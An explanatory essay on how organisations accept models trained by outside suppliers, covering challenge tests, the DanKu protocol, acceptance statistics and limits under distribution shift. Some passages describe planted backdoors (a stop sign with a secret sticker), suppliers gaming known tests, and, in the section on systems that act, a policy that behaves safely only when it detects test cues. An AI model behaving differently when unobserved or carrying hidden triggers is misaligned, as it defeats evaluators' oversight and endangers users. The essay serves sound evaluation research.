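# Accepting a model trained by someone else: what a challenge test shows and what it leaves open

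## How a requester decides whether to accept a model trained by someone else

Many organisations order machine-learning models from an outside firm or developer (the *supplier*) instead of training their own. When a model arrives, the organisation that ordered it (the *requester*) has to decide whether it is good enough to pay for and use. The requester usually tests the model on a *challenge set*, which consists of examples that the supplier has never seen and to which the requester already knows the right answers. It accepts the model if it gets enough of them right. The *acceptance rule* is the minimum score the model needs to be accepted.

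A trained model is a computer program containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers choose the program's general form, and training sets the weights. During training, an algorithm runs the program on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The result is essentially a file of numbers, and for all but the smallest models, nobody can read that file and say what the model will do with a given input. People have to run the model to find out, which is why acceptance depends so heavily on testing.

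Training takes data, computing power and skilled staff, and a requester may lack any of these. *Golden Grain* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2020), a design for a model marketplace, notes that many start-ups have no experienced data science team. A requester could often rent online access to a supplier's model instead, but *Gimme That Model!* (Amorós, Hafiz and colleagues) lists reasons to want the model itself. A car has to work without an internet connection, some customers cannot send private data to an outside service, and some want to train the model further on their own data.

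Third-party implementations made up 39% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported in 2026, and 53% of those they rated highly material, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), which describes a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Two years earlier the shares were 33% and 35%. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives an overall share of 17% for 2022. The mix of respondents changed between surveys, and the category is presumably broader than models trained to order, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of change than of its rate. In the 2026 survey, 34% of respondents said limited transparency into external systems constrained their use of them.

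### The steps of acceptance

Suppose a car maker orders a model that recognises road signs. It first writes a specification that covers the model's task, the kind of pictures it will be given and the acceptance rule, say 98% of signs correct. The supplier then trains the model, on its own photographs or on some that the car maker provides, and delivers it as a file or as a service that the car maker can query. The car maker runs the challenge test and then accepts the model, rejects it or sends it back for more work. Once accepted, the model is used on whatever signs appear on the road.

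The challenge photographs come from a larger population of possible photographs, such as daytime pictures from German motorways. This population is the *tested distribution*. If the cars are sold in Norway and encounter snow-covered signs, the model's inputs will differ from the tested distribution. This difference is called *distribution shift*.

Developers divide their examples into training, validation and test data. The algorithm fits the model's weights to the training data. The supplier uses validation data for choices that the fitting does not settle, such as how large the model should be or when to stop training, by building several versions and keeping the one that performs best on those data. Test data are used at the end for an independent check, and a challenge set is test data that the requester controls. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's main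 law on AI, makes the same distinctions and gives the purpose of testing data as confirming a system's expected performance before it goes on the market.

The examples must be unseen because a model with enough weights can store its training examples. A lookup table of ten thousand photographs, each with the name of its sign, would score 100% on those photographs and be useless on a new one. Real models rarely fail so completely, but many do better on examples they trained on than on new ones, which is called overfitting. A supplier can also spoil a test without training on it. If it builds fifty versions and delivers the one with the best score on the challenge set, it has used test data as validation data, and that score will tend to overstate how well the model does on new examples. Both are cases of *leakage*, in which the supplier's training or selection has drawn on the test examples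 or on information about them.

### What black-box and white-box access give the requester

A challenge test needs very little access to the model. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a test set requires only black-box access, which is the ability to design inputs, run the system on them and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer, and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between.

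*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data and training pipeline as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues put them in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Their narrower definition of white-box access is more useful for deciding whether to accept a model, because a supplier can hand over all the weights but withhold its training data and methods. A firm that only deploys another company's model often has even less access. *AI Forensics* treats such a firm as the typical grey-box case, with its own logs and prompts but neither the weights nor the training data.

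Black-box access is still quite useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much, because it lets them repeatedly test the actual system in situations that have not yet arisen. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That seems right for the inputs the tester tried, as long as nobody changes the system afterwards, but the guarantee does not extend to other inputs. Casper and colleagues focus on those other inputs. There are far too many to cover, so testers choose by rules of thumb, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding failures that typical test sets miss. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A tester who has the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would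 most disrupt the answer, look for the internal mechanism behind a fault, or briefly retrain the model to bring out dormant abilities.

### A complete procedure: the DanKu protocol

Even with a simple test, someone has to go first, and Amorós and colleagues describe the problems with the obvious arrangements. If the requester pays first, the supplier can send a poor model or none. If the supplier hands over the model first, the requester can claim it failed, refuse to pay and keep it. If the requester sends the test inputs and asks for answers, the supplier may have paid people to label the pictures by hand.

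One proposed remedy uses homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. The supplier runs its model on encrypted test inputs that it cannot read. After paying, the requester runs the same inputs through the delivered model and compares the answers. This catches a supplier who delivers a different model, but only if the two models give different answers to the test inputs.

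*Trustless Machine Learning Contracts* (Kurtulmus and Daniel, 2018) describes DanKu, a protocol in which neither the requester nor the supplier controls the sequence. Kurtulmus and Daniel worked at Algorithmia, a start-up with a marketplace for machine-learning models. DanKu runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Ethereum can also hold small programs called smart contracts, which nobody can alter once they are in place. In DanKu, a requester sets up such a contract and anyone may act as supplier.

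The requester first locks the reward into the contract, so that suppliers need not trust it to pay, and fixes the deadlines and the scoring function. It then divides its labelled data into groups of five examples, adds a random number to each group, and publishes a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the data but nobody can feasibly turn back into the data. If the requester later changed even one example, the hash would no longer match. Without the random numbers, suppliers could hash likely groups of data, compare the results with the published hashes, and discover the test set in advance.

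Next the contract randomly selects 80% of the groups for training, using the hashes of recent blocks in the ledger, and leaves the rest for the test. If the requester could choose the test groups, it could fill them with false labels, watch every model fail and keep the models without paying. The requester can still wait for a split that favours it, but the contract allows only five blocks, about a minute, and so roughly five tries. With G groups, of which k go to training, there are C(G, k) possible splits, and Kurtulmus and Daniel put the chance of getting the requester's ideal split at 5 / C(G, k). That chance is 11% for 10 groups and about 0.1% for 20 groups (100 examples), which can be split in 4,845 ways.

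That figure understates the risk, because a cheating requester doesn't need a perfect split. A requester who had planted four false groups among the twenty, and needed at least three of them in the test, would succeed in 65 of the 4,845 possible splits. Over five independent tries, the chance of at least one success is about 6.5%. Using more groups reduces this risk too.

The requester now reveals the training groups, and the contract checks them against the hashes. Suppliers train their models and upload the weights before the deadline. The requester reveals the test groups only after submissions close, so no supplier can have trained on them. A requester who sees that it will have to pay might withhold them. In that case suppliers can have their models scored on the training data and still get paid. Kurtulmus and Daniel call this "far from ideal" and a last resort, since it rewards the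 memorising that a test should expose.

Finally, the contract runs the submitted models on the test groups and computes their scores. Suppliers can't label the data by hand here because the contract computes the outputs from the uploaded weights. Suppliers trigger the scoring one model at a time. An earlier version scored every submission in a single call, so too many entries could have exceeded Ethereum's limit on computation and left the contract permanently stuck. The supplier of the best model that satisfies the acceptance rule gets the reward. If no model satisfies it, the requester gets the money back. If models are identical, the earlier submission wins, which discourages plain copying. But anyone can read the uploaded weights, so a late entrant could presumably train a rival's model a little further and beat it.

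These measures protect one score on one pool of data from cheating. DanKu does not check how the winning model behaves on any other kind of input, and its rules make such a check hard to add. Kurtulmus and Daniel treat a test set from a different distribution than the training data as a way of cheating suppliers out of their fee, and they have a point about fair payment. But a car maker could not use DanKu to test how a model handles snow when its training data had none. It would have to put snow pictures into the pool, and on average four fifths of them would go to the suppliers for training. The requester also receives the winning model's full weights, but the decision to pay depends only on the model's outputs.

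DanKu, an early design, could handle only small models and datasets because it ran on Ethereum. Kurtulmus and Daniel calculated that storing MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that takes up less than 12 megabytes, would have cost about $302,500 at January 2018 prices. The technology news site GeekWire covered a trial contest that Algorithmia held that year. Contestants received 500 county results from the 2016 US presidential election and had to predict how a county voted from its latitude and longitude alone. The pass mark was 50%, and the winner reached 83% with a network kept small by the blockchain's limits. Donald Trump carried roughly five in six counties in 2016, so if the sample mirrored the country, a model that always answered "Republican" would have scored about as well. The contract could enforce the acceptance rule, but it could not ensure that the rule was sensible.

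Later designs moved the heavy work off the blockchain. In Golden Grain, the supplier commits to its model inside a protected area of a processor before the test samples arrive. This keeps the model private and avoids the cost of storing it on the blockchain.

Working markets now exist, though they look like a niche. *Gradients* (Subia-Waud, 2025) describes one in which customers bring data and 10 to 20 suppliers compete to adapt an existing language model to it. The operator scores the results on withheld examples and, with less weight, on artificial variants of the customer's data, a modest step towards testing on inputs that differ from the originals. Since July 2025, suppliers have also been able to submit their training code for the operator to run on its own machines, and the plan was to require this from October 2025 (Learn Bittensor, *Gradients*). In a related use, about 20 participants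 jointly trained one large language model while software on the same blockchain network, Bittensor, scored each contribution and selected which to include (Clark, 2026, *ImportAI 449*).

### Three questions about a pass

Suppose the road-sign model gets 980 of 1,000 challenge photographs right and the car maker accepts it. What the car maker has learned depends on the answers to three questions, and the evidence on them comes from different kinds of work.

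The car maker needs to know whether the score would hold for the next million photographs of the same kind, of which the thousand it tested are only a sample. This is a statistical question, and the answer depends on how the car maker drew the sample and how large it is.

A model's score may not carry over to different inputs, even if the supplier is honest. A supplier who carefully trained the model on clear pictures may know no more than the car maker about how it will perform in snow. Testing it on another ten thousand clear pictures would measure its score on clear pictures more precisely, but its performance in snow would remain as uncertain as before.

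The supplier might have arranged the pass through leakage, in which case the 98% is not a fair measure even for ordinary photographs. Or it might have built in a *backdoor*, behaviour that the trainer plants and that appears only on inputs prepared with a secret, such as a stop sign bearing a particular small sticker. The 98% would then be accurate, because the challenge set would almost certainly contain no such sticker, and the car maker would have no reason to look for one.

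## What a passed test proves about cases like those tested

A challenge test is a form of sampling inspection. A factory that buys bolts in bulk measures a few hundred and accepts or returns the whole load based on the result, and statisticians have long known how to calculate how often such decisions are wrong. The same calculations apply to a model when the challenge set is a random sample from the tested distribution. The test score is then an estimate of the model's *true accuracy*, which is the share of all inputs in that distribution that the model would get right.

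### Accepting bad models and rejecting good ones

Write a for the true accuracy and n for the number of challenge examples. The model gets each example right with probability a and wrong with probability 1 − a, independently of the others. Any particular sequence with k right answers has probability a^k (1 − a)^(n − k), and there are C(n, k) such sequences, so

P(exactly k right) = C(n, k) a^k (1 − a)^(n − k)

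This is the binomial distribution. Summing it over every k that satisfies the acceptance rule gives the probability that the requester accepts the model. Here are the results for a rule that requires 94% of answers to be right.

| True accuracy | Chance of acceptance, 94 of 100 | Chance of acceptance, 940 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 93% |
| 94% | 61% | 53% |
| 92% | 30% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% | under 0.01% |

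If the car maker needs 94%, the 95% model is good and the 92% model is bad. With 100 photographs, the car maker would reject the good model 23% of the time and accept the bad one 30% of the time. Inspectors call the first error the producer's risk and the second the consumer's risk. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies these terms to software. A stricter rule lowers the consumer's risk but raises the producer's. If a model must get 97 of 100 right, the bad model passes 4% of the time, but the good one passes only 26% of the time. The car maker needs more photographs to reduce both risks.

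A client who suspects a reseller of substituting a cheaper model for the promised one faces the same limit. *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services* (Canim, Kundu and Payne, 2019) suggests sending the same labelled inputs to the reseller and to the original service and comparing their accuracy. With 100 inputs, a gap of three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

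Under the road-sign rule from the previous section, which requires at least 980 right out of 1,000, a model with a true accuracy of exactly 98% would fail 44% of the time. A supplier who wants a 95% chance of passing needs a true accuracy of about 98.6%. A model slightly below 98% would also pass quite often, so a pass is limited evidence that the model reaches 98%. A requester who wants stronger evidence has to set the pass mark above the requirement. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of such a rule for a customer-support system, which is accepted only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. With 1,000 independent conversations, that allows at most 16 serious failures, a rate of 1.6%.

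### How far the score may be from the true accuracy

Once the car maker has a score of 98%, it will want to know which true accuracies are compatible with it. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a simple answer. For n independent examples, the probability that the score differs from the true accuracy by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

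ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

For 1,000 examples, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from 93.7% to 100%. An exact binomial calculation gives a much narrower interval, about 96.9% to 98.8%, because right-or-wrong scores vary little when nearly all the answers are right. Hoeffding's formula doesn't take this into account, but unlike the binomial calculation, it works for any score between 0 and 1, including partial credit.

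The formula doesn't include the number of weights in the model or the number of times anyone will use it. A test on a thousand random photographs therefore estimates the model's accuracy on the next billion as well as on the next million. Halving the interval takes four times as many examples, and estimating accuracy to within plus or minus one percentage point takes about 18,400.

The 95% means that if the car maker repeated the exercise many times with fresh photographs, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The probability that this model's accuracy lies in this particular interval can differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the car maker had reason to believe beforehand.

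### When the test finds no failures

For some uses, the requester wants a very low failure rate and will accept only a model that makes no mistakes in the test. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n examples without a failure is (1 − f)^n. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 examples. So after 3,000 examples without a failure, the requester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n examples without a failure is about 3/n.

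The producer's risk is large. A model that fails once in 10,000 inputs, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 examples. Allowing one mistake would reduce this risk, but the test would then need about 4,700 examples to support the same claim.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the chance that a system with no failures so far will keep working. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after a failure-free period of length t₀ the chance of a further period t without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A model that got 3,000 photographs right therefore has a 50% chance of getting the next 3,000 all right, and about a 9% chance of getting the next 30,000 all right.

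Such tests mostly miss rare failures. Suppose the model misreads a sign only under an odd reflection that occurs in one photograph in a million. A test of 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of including one, yet ten million uses would produce about ten failures. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the expected number of failures in a test is the number of samples times the failure probability, so ordinary sampling becomes less precise as failures become rarer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Failures can therefore appear in use even if the inputs are of the same kind as those tested.

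A pass still limits the combined rate of all such failures, including those nobody has thought of. This is useful because many faults are negligible individually. In a study of large IBM software products that Zhao cites, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. But for road signs, a combined rate of just under 1 in 1,000 may be far too high. Whether the requester can test for a much lower rate is a question aviation engineers faced decades ago.

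### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, or a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. A single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years. A test that stops at the first failure is also poor at detecting bad software. If the chance of rejecting software that meets the requirement is held to 5%, the chance of accepting software ten times worse than required exceeds 50%. Waiting for three failures reduces that chance to about 1%, but takes 342 years with the 10,000 copies.

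They also considered ways around the problem. Engineers can repair the software after each failure and extrapolate the improvement, but for one experimental program this required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Engineers can also run several independently written versions and take a majority vote, much as a requester might order models from three suppliers. The combination would be extremely reliable if the versions failed independently, but when researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens because some inputs are hard for everyone, so one version's failure makes another's more likely.

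The obstacle is less absolute for many trained models. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so even a short flight gives it many chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculated that for a system making one decision a day, with each decision taking a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A road-sign model can also process stored photographs much faster than a car encounters signs. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, held that the basic message was still valid but rejected any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about whether the test judges outputs correctly then matter more. For the car maker, showing a failure rate below one in a million takes three million labelled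 photographs, which at ten seconds per label is over 8,000 hours of work. A large firm could afford this, but the labels would have to be almost perfect.

### Prior evidence and focused testing

One reply to Butler and Finelli is that testers usually know something about a system before they test it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops this argument for self-driving cars. It starts from the widely cited *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), whose method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are as safe as human drivers.

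Suppose an assessor is already confident to degree θ that the failure rate meets an engineering goal g, and wants to support a looser claim, that the rate is below b. Zhao and colleagues assume the least favourable beliefs consistent with this, in which the remaining 1 − θ sits right at the edge of the claim. After n miles without failure, confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

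With 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough to reach 95% confidence. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million miles, more than with no prior at all. Strong priors also help little once failures occur. For a slightly tighter claim and 43 fatalities, the calculation with the 90% prior still requires 79 billion miles, while the classical calculation requires 5 billion.

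In the favourable case, most of the confidence comes from the prior, and the test only raises it from 90% to 95%. So the reply works if the requester has good grounds for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional means. A supplier's record is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n comparable projects, someone who began with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten good models in a row would leave a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh is bad, assuming the eleventh job resembles the others.

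Another way to reduce the number of runs needed is to test more where failures are likely. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, note that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million random runs. They gave language models school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and found that failures clustered. In one problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. They used early failures to find which values cause trouble, tested those values more often, and corrected for the imbalance afterwards. If an input appears ten times as often in the test as in the target population, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. This reduced the number of runs by a factor of up to 156.

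That is a gain, but the setting was favourable. The computer could generate every problem and its correct answer, the experimenters knew how often each value should occur, and they reported only on problems with enough failures to measure. A car maker has none of these advantages with its photographs. Eshra and colleagues do without labelled failures by estimating the probability of each step towards more severe behaviour, such as ever longer runaway responses, and multiplying those probabilities. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but their probabilities refer to an artificial population of prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the queries that came closest to producing a harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of the misuse cases.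 That would help a developer decide what to investigate, but it is much too imprecise for an acceptance rule.

### What the calculations assume

All the figures above depend on how the requester ran the test. First, the examples must be independent random draws from the tested distribution. Zhao distinguishes tests meant to find faults, which deliberately use hard or suspicious cases, from acceptance tests, which should resemble intended use. A score on hard cases does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use unless the tester reweights the cases.

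Dependence between test cases is harder to notice. If 1,000 photographs come from 50 drives, 20 from each, the same rain or dirty lens can affect many of them at once. If errors on the same drive have a correlation of 0.2, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the photographs provide about as much information as 208 independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that failures in a row call for more additional testing than the same number scattered through the test.

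Wrong labels can raise or lower a model's score. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong at random and the model's true accuracy is exactly 98%. Its expected score falls to about 97%, and its chance of getting at least 980 out of 1,000 right drops from 56% to about 4%. The effect is worse for a test that allows no failures. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect model has a 95% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 3,000 examples. But if the same people labelled the challenge set and the training data, and made the same mistakes in both, the model may have learned those mistakes, and the test will count them as correct answers. A larger test with the same labelling mistakes gives a more precise score but doesn't remove the error they cause.

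The calculated risks also apply only to a single attempt at the test. A bad model with a 30% chance of passing one test has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three, even if each test uses fresh examples.

Finally, the supplier must freeze the model before the test and leave it unchanged afterwards. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test evidence supports a reliability claim only for the same version of the software. For a language-model service, Zhao counts the weights and the surrounding instructions, filters and document retrieval as part of the version. Even a probable improvement can require a lot of new evidence. In the self-driving example, Zhao and colleagues suppose that the old version has completed its 69 million miles and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is no worse. The new version still needs 19 million miles of its own, or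 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident.

### How an average can hide a failing group

A model can pass a test that meets all these conditions and still have a serious fault. If 20 of the 1,000 photographs show a level-crossing sign and the model gets all of them wrong, it can still score 980 and pass. The estimate of overall accuracy is sound, but it does not show that the model cannot recognise level crossings. The average also depends on the mix of inputs. Zhao reports that the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A customer whose work is nine-tenths the first kind would see about 87% accuracy, and one with the opposite mix about 59%.

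An average can also combine errors that have very different consequences. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should carry on or intervene. The monitor can err by braking for nothing or by missing a danger. The paper shows that when records count failures without separating the two, even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

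Reporting separate scores for each group would expose the level-crossing failure, but small groups give weak evidence of success. If the model had got all 20 level-crossing signs right, the car maker could say with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 14% of them. Checking more groups also makes a misleading result more likely. To get Hoeffding intervals of plus or minus 4.3 points that hold for 20 kinds of sign at once, the car maker would need about 1,800 photographs of each, or 36,000 in all.

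The car maker can spend less by choosing in advance the few types of sign on which errors would do the most harm. If the model reads about 300 stop signs without an error, that is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate on stop signs is below 1%. Stop signs will then make up a larger share of the test than of the signs on the road, so the car maker has to give them less weight when it calculates overall accuracy.

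## What theory allows a requester to conclude about untested kinds of input

Suppose the car maker's challenge set contains only clear photographs, and two models give identical answers on every possible clear photograph. In snow, one reads every sign correctly and the other misreads every sign. A test on clear photographs gives both models the same score, however many photographs it uses. Unless the car maker has other grounds for excluding the second model, a pass is compatible with any error rate in snow from 0% to 100%.

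An honest supplier can also produce the bad model. If m untested inputs each have two possible answers, a model can answer them in 2^m ways, all consistent with the same test result. Averaged over all these ways, half the answers are right, no better than tossing a coin. To expect better, the car maker has to assume something about either how much the inputs in use differ from the test inputs or which models the supplier's training is likely to produce.

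### What a limit on the shift buys

The simplest assumption limits how many of the inputs are new. Suppose a share p of the inputs in use is of new kinds, the rest follow the tested distribution, and the model's error rate on the tested distribution is e. Then

(1 − p)e ≤ error in use ≤ (1 − p)e + p

Suppose snow covers 20% of the signs that cars pass in Norway, and a model has a 2% error rate on a test that contained no snow. Its error rate in use then lies between 1.6% and 21.6%, with the upper figure reached if the model gets every snow-covered sign wrong.

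If the test did contain some snow, the car maker can use a different bound. Write P(x) for the probability of input x in the test and Q(x) for its probability in use, and suppose that Q(x) is at most C times P(x) for every x. Each input that the model gets wrong then adds at most C times as much to the error in use as it adds to the tested error, so

error in use ≤ C × tested error

If snow made up 4% of the test and makes up 20% of use, C is 5 and the error in use is at most 10%. The model would reach that limit if all 20 of its mistakes in 1,000 photographs were among the 40 taken in snow. The car maker can check how many were. If the model got only 4 of the 40 wrong, weighting the error rates with and without snow by their shares in use gives an estimate of 3.3%. This estimate is imprecise because 4 mistakes in 40 are compatible with a true error rate in snow anywhere from about 3% to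 24%.

The tested error is an estimate, and a score of 980 out of 1,000 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.1%. Using 3.1% instead of the measured 2% raises the first bound from 21.6% to 22.5% and the second from 10% to about 15%. The second bound rises more because C multiplies the sampling error too.

The second bound also requires the limit C to hold for every input, not just for snow as a category. If all 40 snow photographs came from one road after a light fall, the test gave no weight to signs half buried in drifts, so no finite C covers them. The right answer for a given picture must also be the same in use as in the test. Training data alone may not show whether a correction for the shift is safe. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes pairs of tasks that look the same in the available data, yet reweighting the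 examples helps a lot in one and does great damage in the other.

When a condition is very rare in the test, C becomes so large that the bound is useless, and Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows that no cleverer analysis of the same test can fully make up for this. Suppose a condition has probability ε in the test and δ in use, and the model's average loss differs by L between that condition and all others. After m random test inputs, any estimate of the risk in use has a worst-case expected error of at least

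(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m

Srivastava gives self-driving in snow as one example. If one test photograph in 10,000 shows snow, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. If snow makes up 20% of use, and the model might be always right or always wrong in it, estimates of the model's error rate in use will be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average. This minimum is cautious, because someone who has to guess between two equally likely error rates 20 points apart, with no evidence either way, will be off by at least 10 points on average.

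### A bound with one term that needs new labels

For photographs, nobody can realistically establish C. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that finite samples do not give accurate estimates of the common measures of distance between arbitrary distributions. They therefore compare the distributions only in ways that matter to a given class of models, such as all neural networks with a particular layout. For every model in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ,

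error in use ≤ tested error + d/2 + 4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The tested error here is the true error rate on the tested distribution, which the challenge set estimates.

Half the divergence, d/2, is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on the tested distribution and how often they disagree on the new one. The car maker can estimate it from unlabelled photographs because this only requires knowing whether the models agree. But if the class contains the two models from the start of this section, which never disagree on clear photographs and always disagree in snow, d/2 is 100 percentage points and the bound allows any error rate.

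The square-root term allows for error in estimating d from m unlabelled inputs of each kind. It depends on v, the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With a million photographs of each kind and δ at 5%, the term is about 7 percentage points for a VC dimension of 10 and 68 for one of 1,000. Neural networks of practical size usually have far larger VC dimensions, so the formula gives no usable number for them. The formula is more useful to a requester for showing what the requester would have to know.

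The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any one model in the class achieves on the tested and new distributions. It is large if no single model in the class can do well on both, for example because the same sign means different things in two countries. The requester cannot measure λ without labels from the new distribution, since it includes an error rate there. The requester may still have good reason to judge that λ is small without measuring it. People read signs in both sunshine and snow, so one rule presumably works for both, though the chosen class of models might not contain it. A requester that had labelled snow photographs would hardly need the bound, because it could test the delivered model on them directly.

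Later work has tightened the formula without removing λ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) holds that a meaningful bound should account for differences both in the inputs and in the rules that label them. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) starts from a version that compares the model being judged with each of the other models in its class, instead of comparing all pairs. For each other model f, it subtracts f's error on the labelled training data from the rate at which the model disagrees with f on the new inputs. The largest such difference, plus λ, bounds the model's error on the new inputs. Everything except λ can be estimated from labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs, and the bound no longer has a separate term for the model's own error on the old distribution. Stavropoulos notes that λ is unavoidable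 in the worst case.

### The same argument for systems that act

A road-sign model answers one picture at a time, but some models take a series of actions, each depending on what happened before. They may also react to cues that they are being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the agreement argument in a form that covers such systems.

In this framework, a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A test, or evaluation regime, can reach only a finite set of histories. A hypothesis is a complete account of how the system would behave in every history. Each hypothesis gives rise to a policy, which sets the probability of each action given the history and a signal z. The signal is anything the system can observe that is correlated with being tested. Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under a test if they give every possible test record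 the same probability. A hypothesis is verifiable if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour only on the finite set of histories that the test can reach.
- The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on z.
- At least two hypotheses have policies that coincide on the tested histories and diverge elsewhere.

Therefore, no test of this kind can tell those two hypotheses apart. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the system's actions. Both policies give the same probabilities to the same actions in every tested history, so every record is equally likely under both, and no decision rule can beat chance.

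The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, because it follows almost by definition once two such hypotheses exist. Santos-Grueiro does not present the result as a universal impossibility, and says that it holds only if nothing fixes behaviour outside the test. He also distinguishes a system that has merely come to rely on features of the test from one that uses those features to pursue a different aim when it is not being tested. The theorem covers both because they can look identical during the test, so it applies whether or not the supplier is honest.

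Santos-Grueiro simulated this with an agent that has to cross a 10 by 10 grid to a goal without stepping on lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, the bridge across the lava always has visible guardrails, but in use only half the layouts have them. The lava is equally dangerous in both settings. A robust policy always avoids the lava, while a conditional policy takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it does not. He ran each policy for 100,000 episodes in each setting.

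| Policy | Failures under test | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional | 0.008% | 48.381% |

In the test, the conditional policy had one fewer failure in 100,000, a difference well within chance. In use, its error rate was close to the most that the first bound allows, which is just over 50% when half the inputs are new and the tested error is 0.008%.

Since he wrote both policies by hand, the simulation is no evidence of how often training produces a policy like the conditional one. It does show that a tester who thought to remove the guardrails could have caught this one with only a few tests. The policy failed in roughly 97% of layouts without guardrails, so three such layouts would almost certainly have exposed it.

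### Whether training rules out the bad models

One reply is that suppliers do not pick models at random from every possible function. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this reply to the "no free lunch" theorems, which generalise the coin-tossing argument by showing that no algorithm can do well on all problems without strong assumptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Very few long sequences of labels have a short program. Among sequences of zeros and ones, fewer than one in a million can be output by a program more than 20 digits shorter than the sequence itself. The paper argues that labellings without patterns are very rare in practice, that real problems share a lot of structure, and that neural networks tend to learn functions with that structure. If so, results that give every function equal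 weight may place little practical limit on machine learning.

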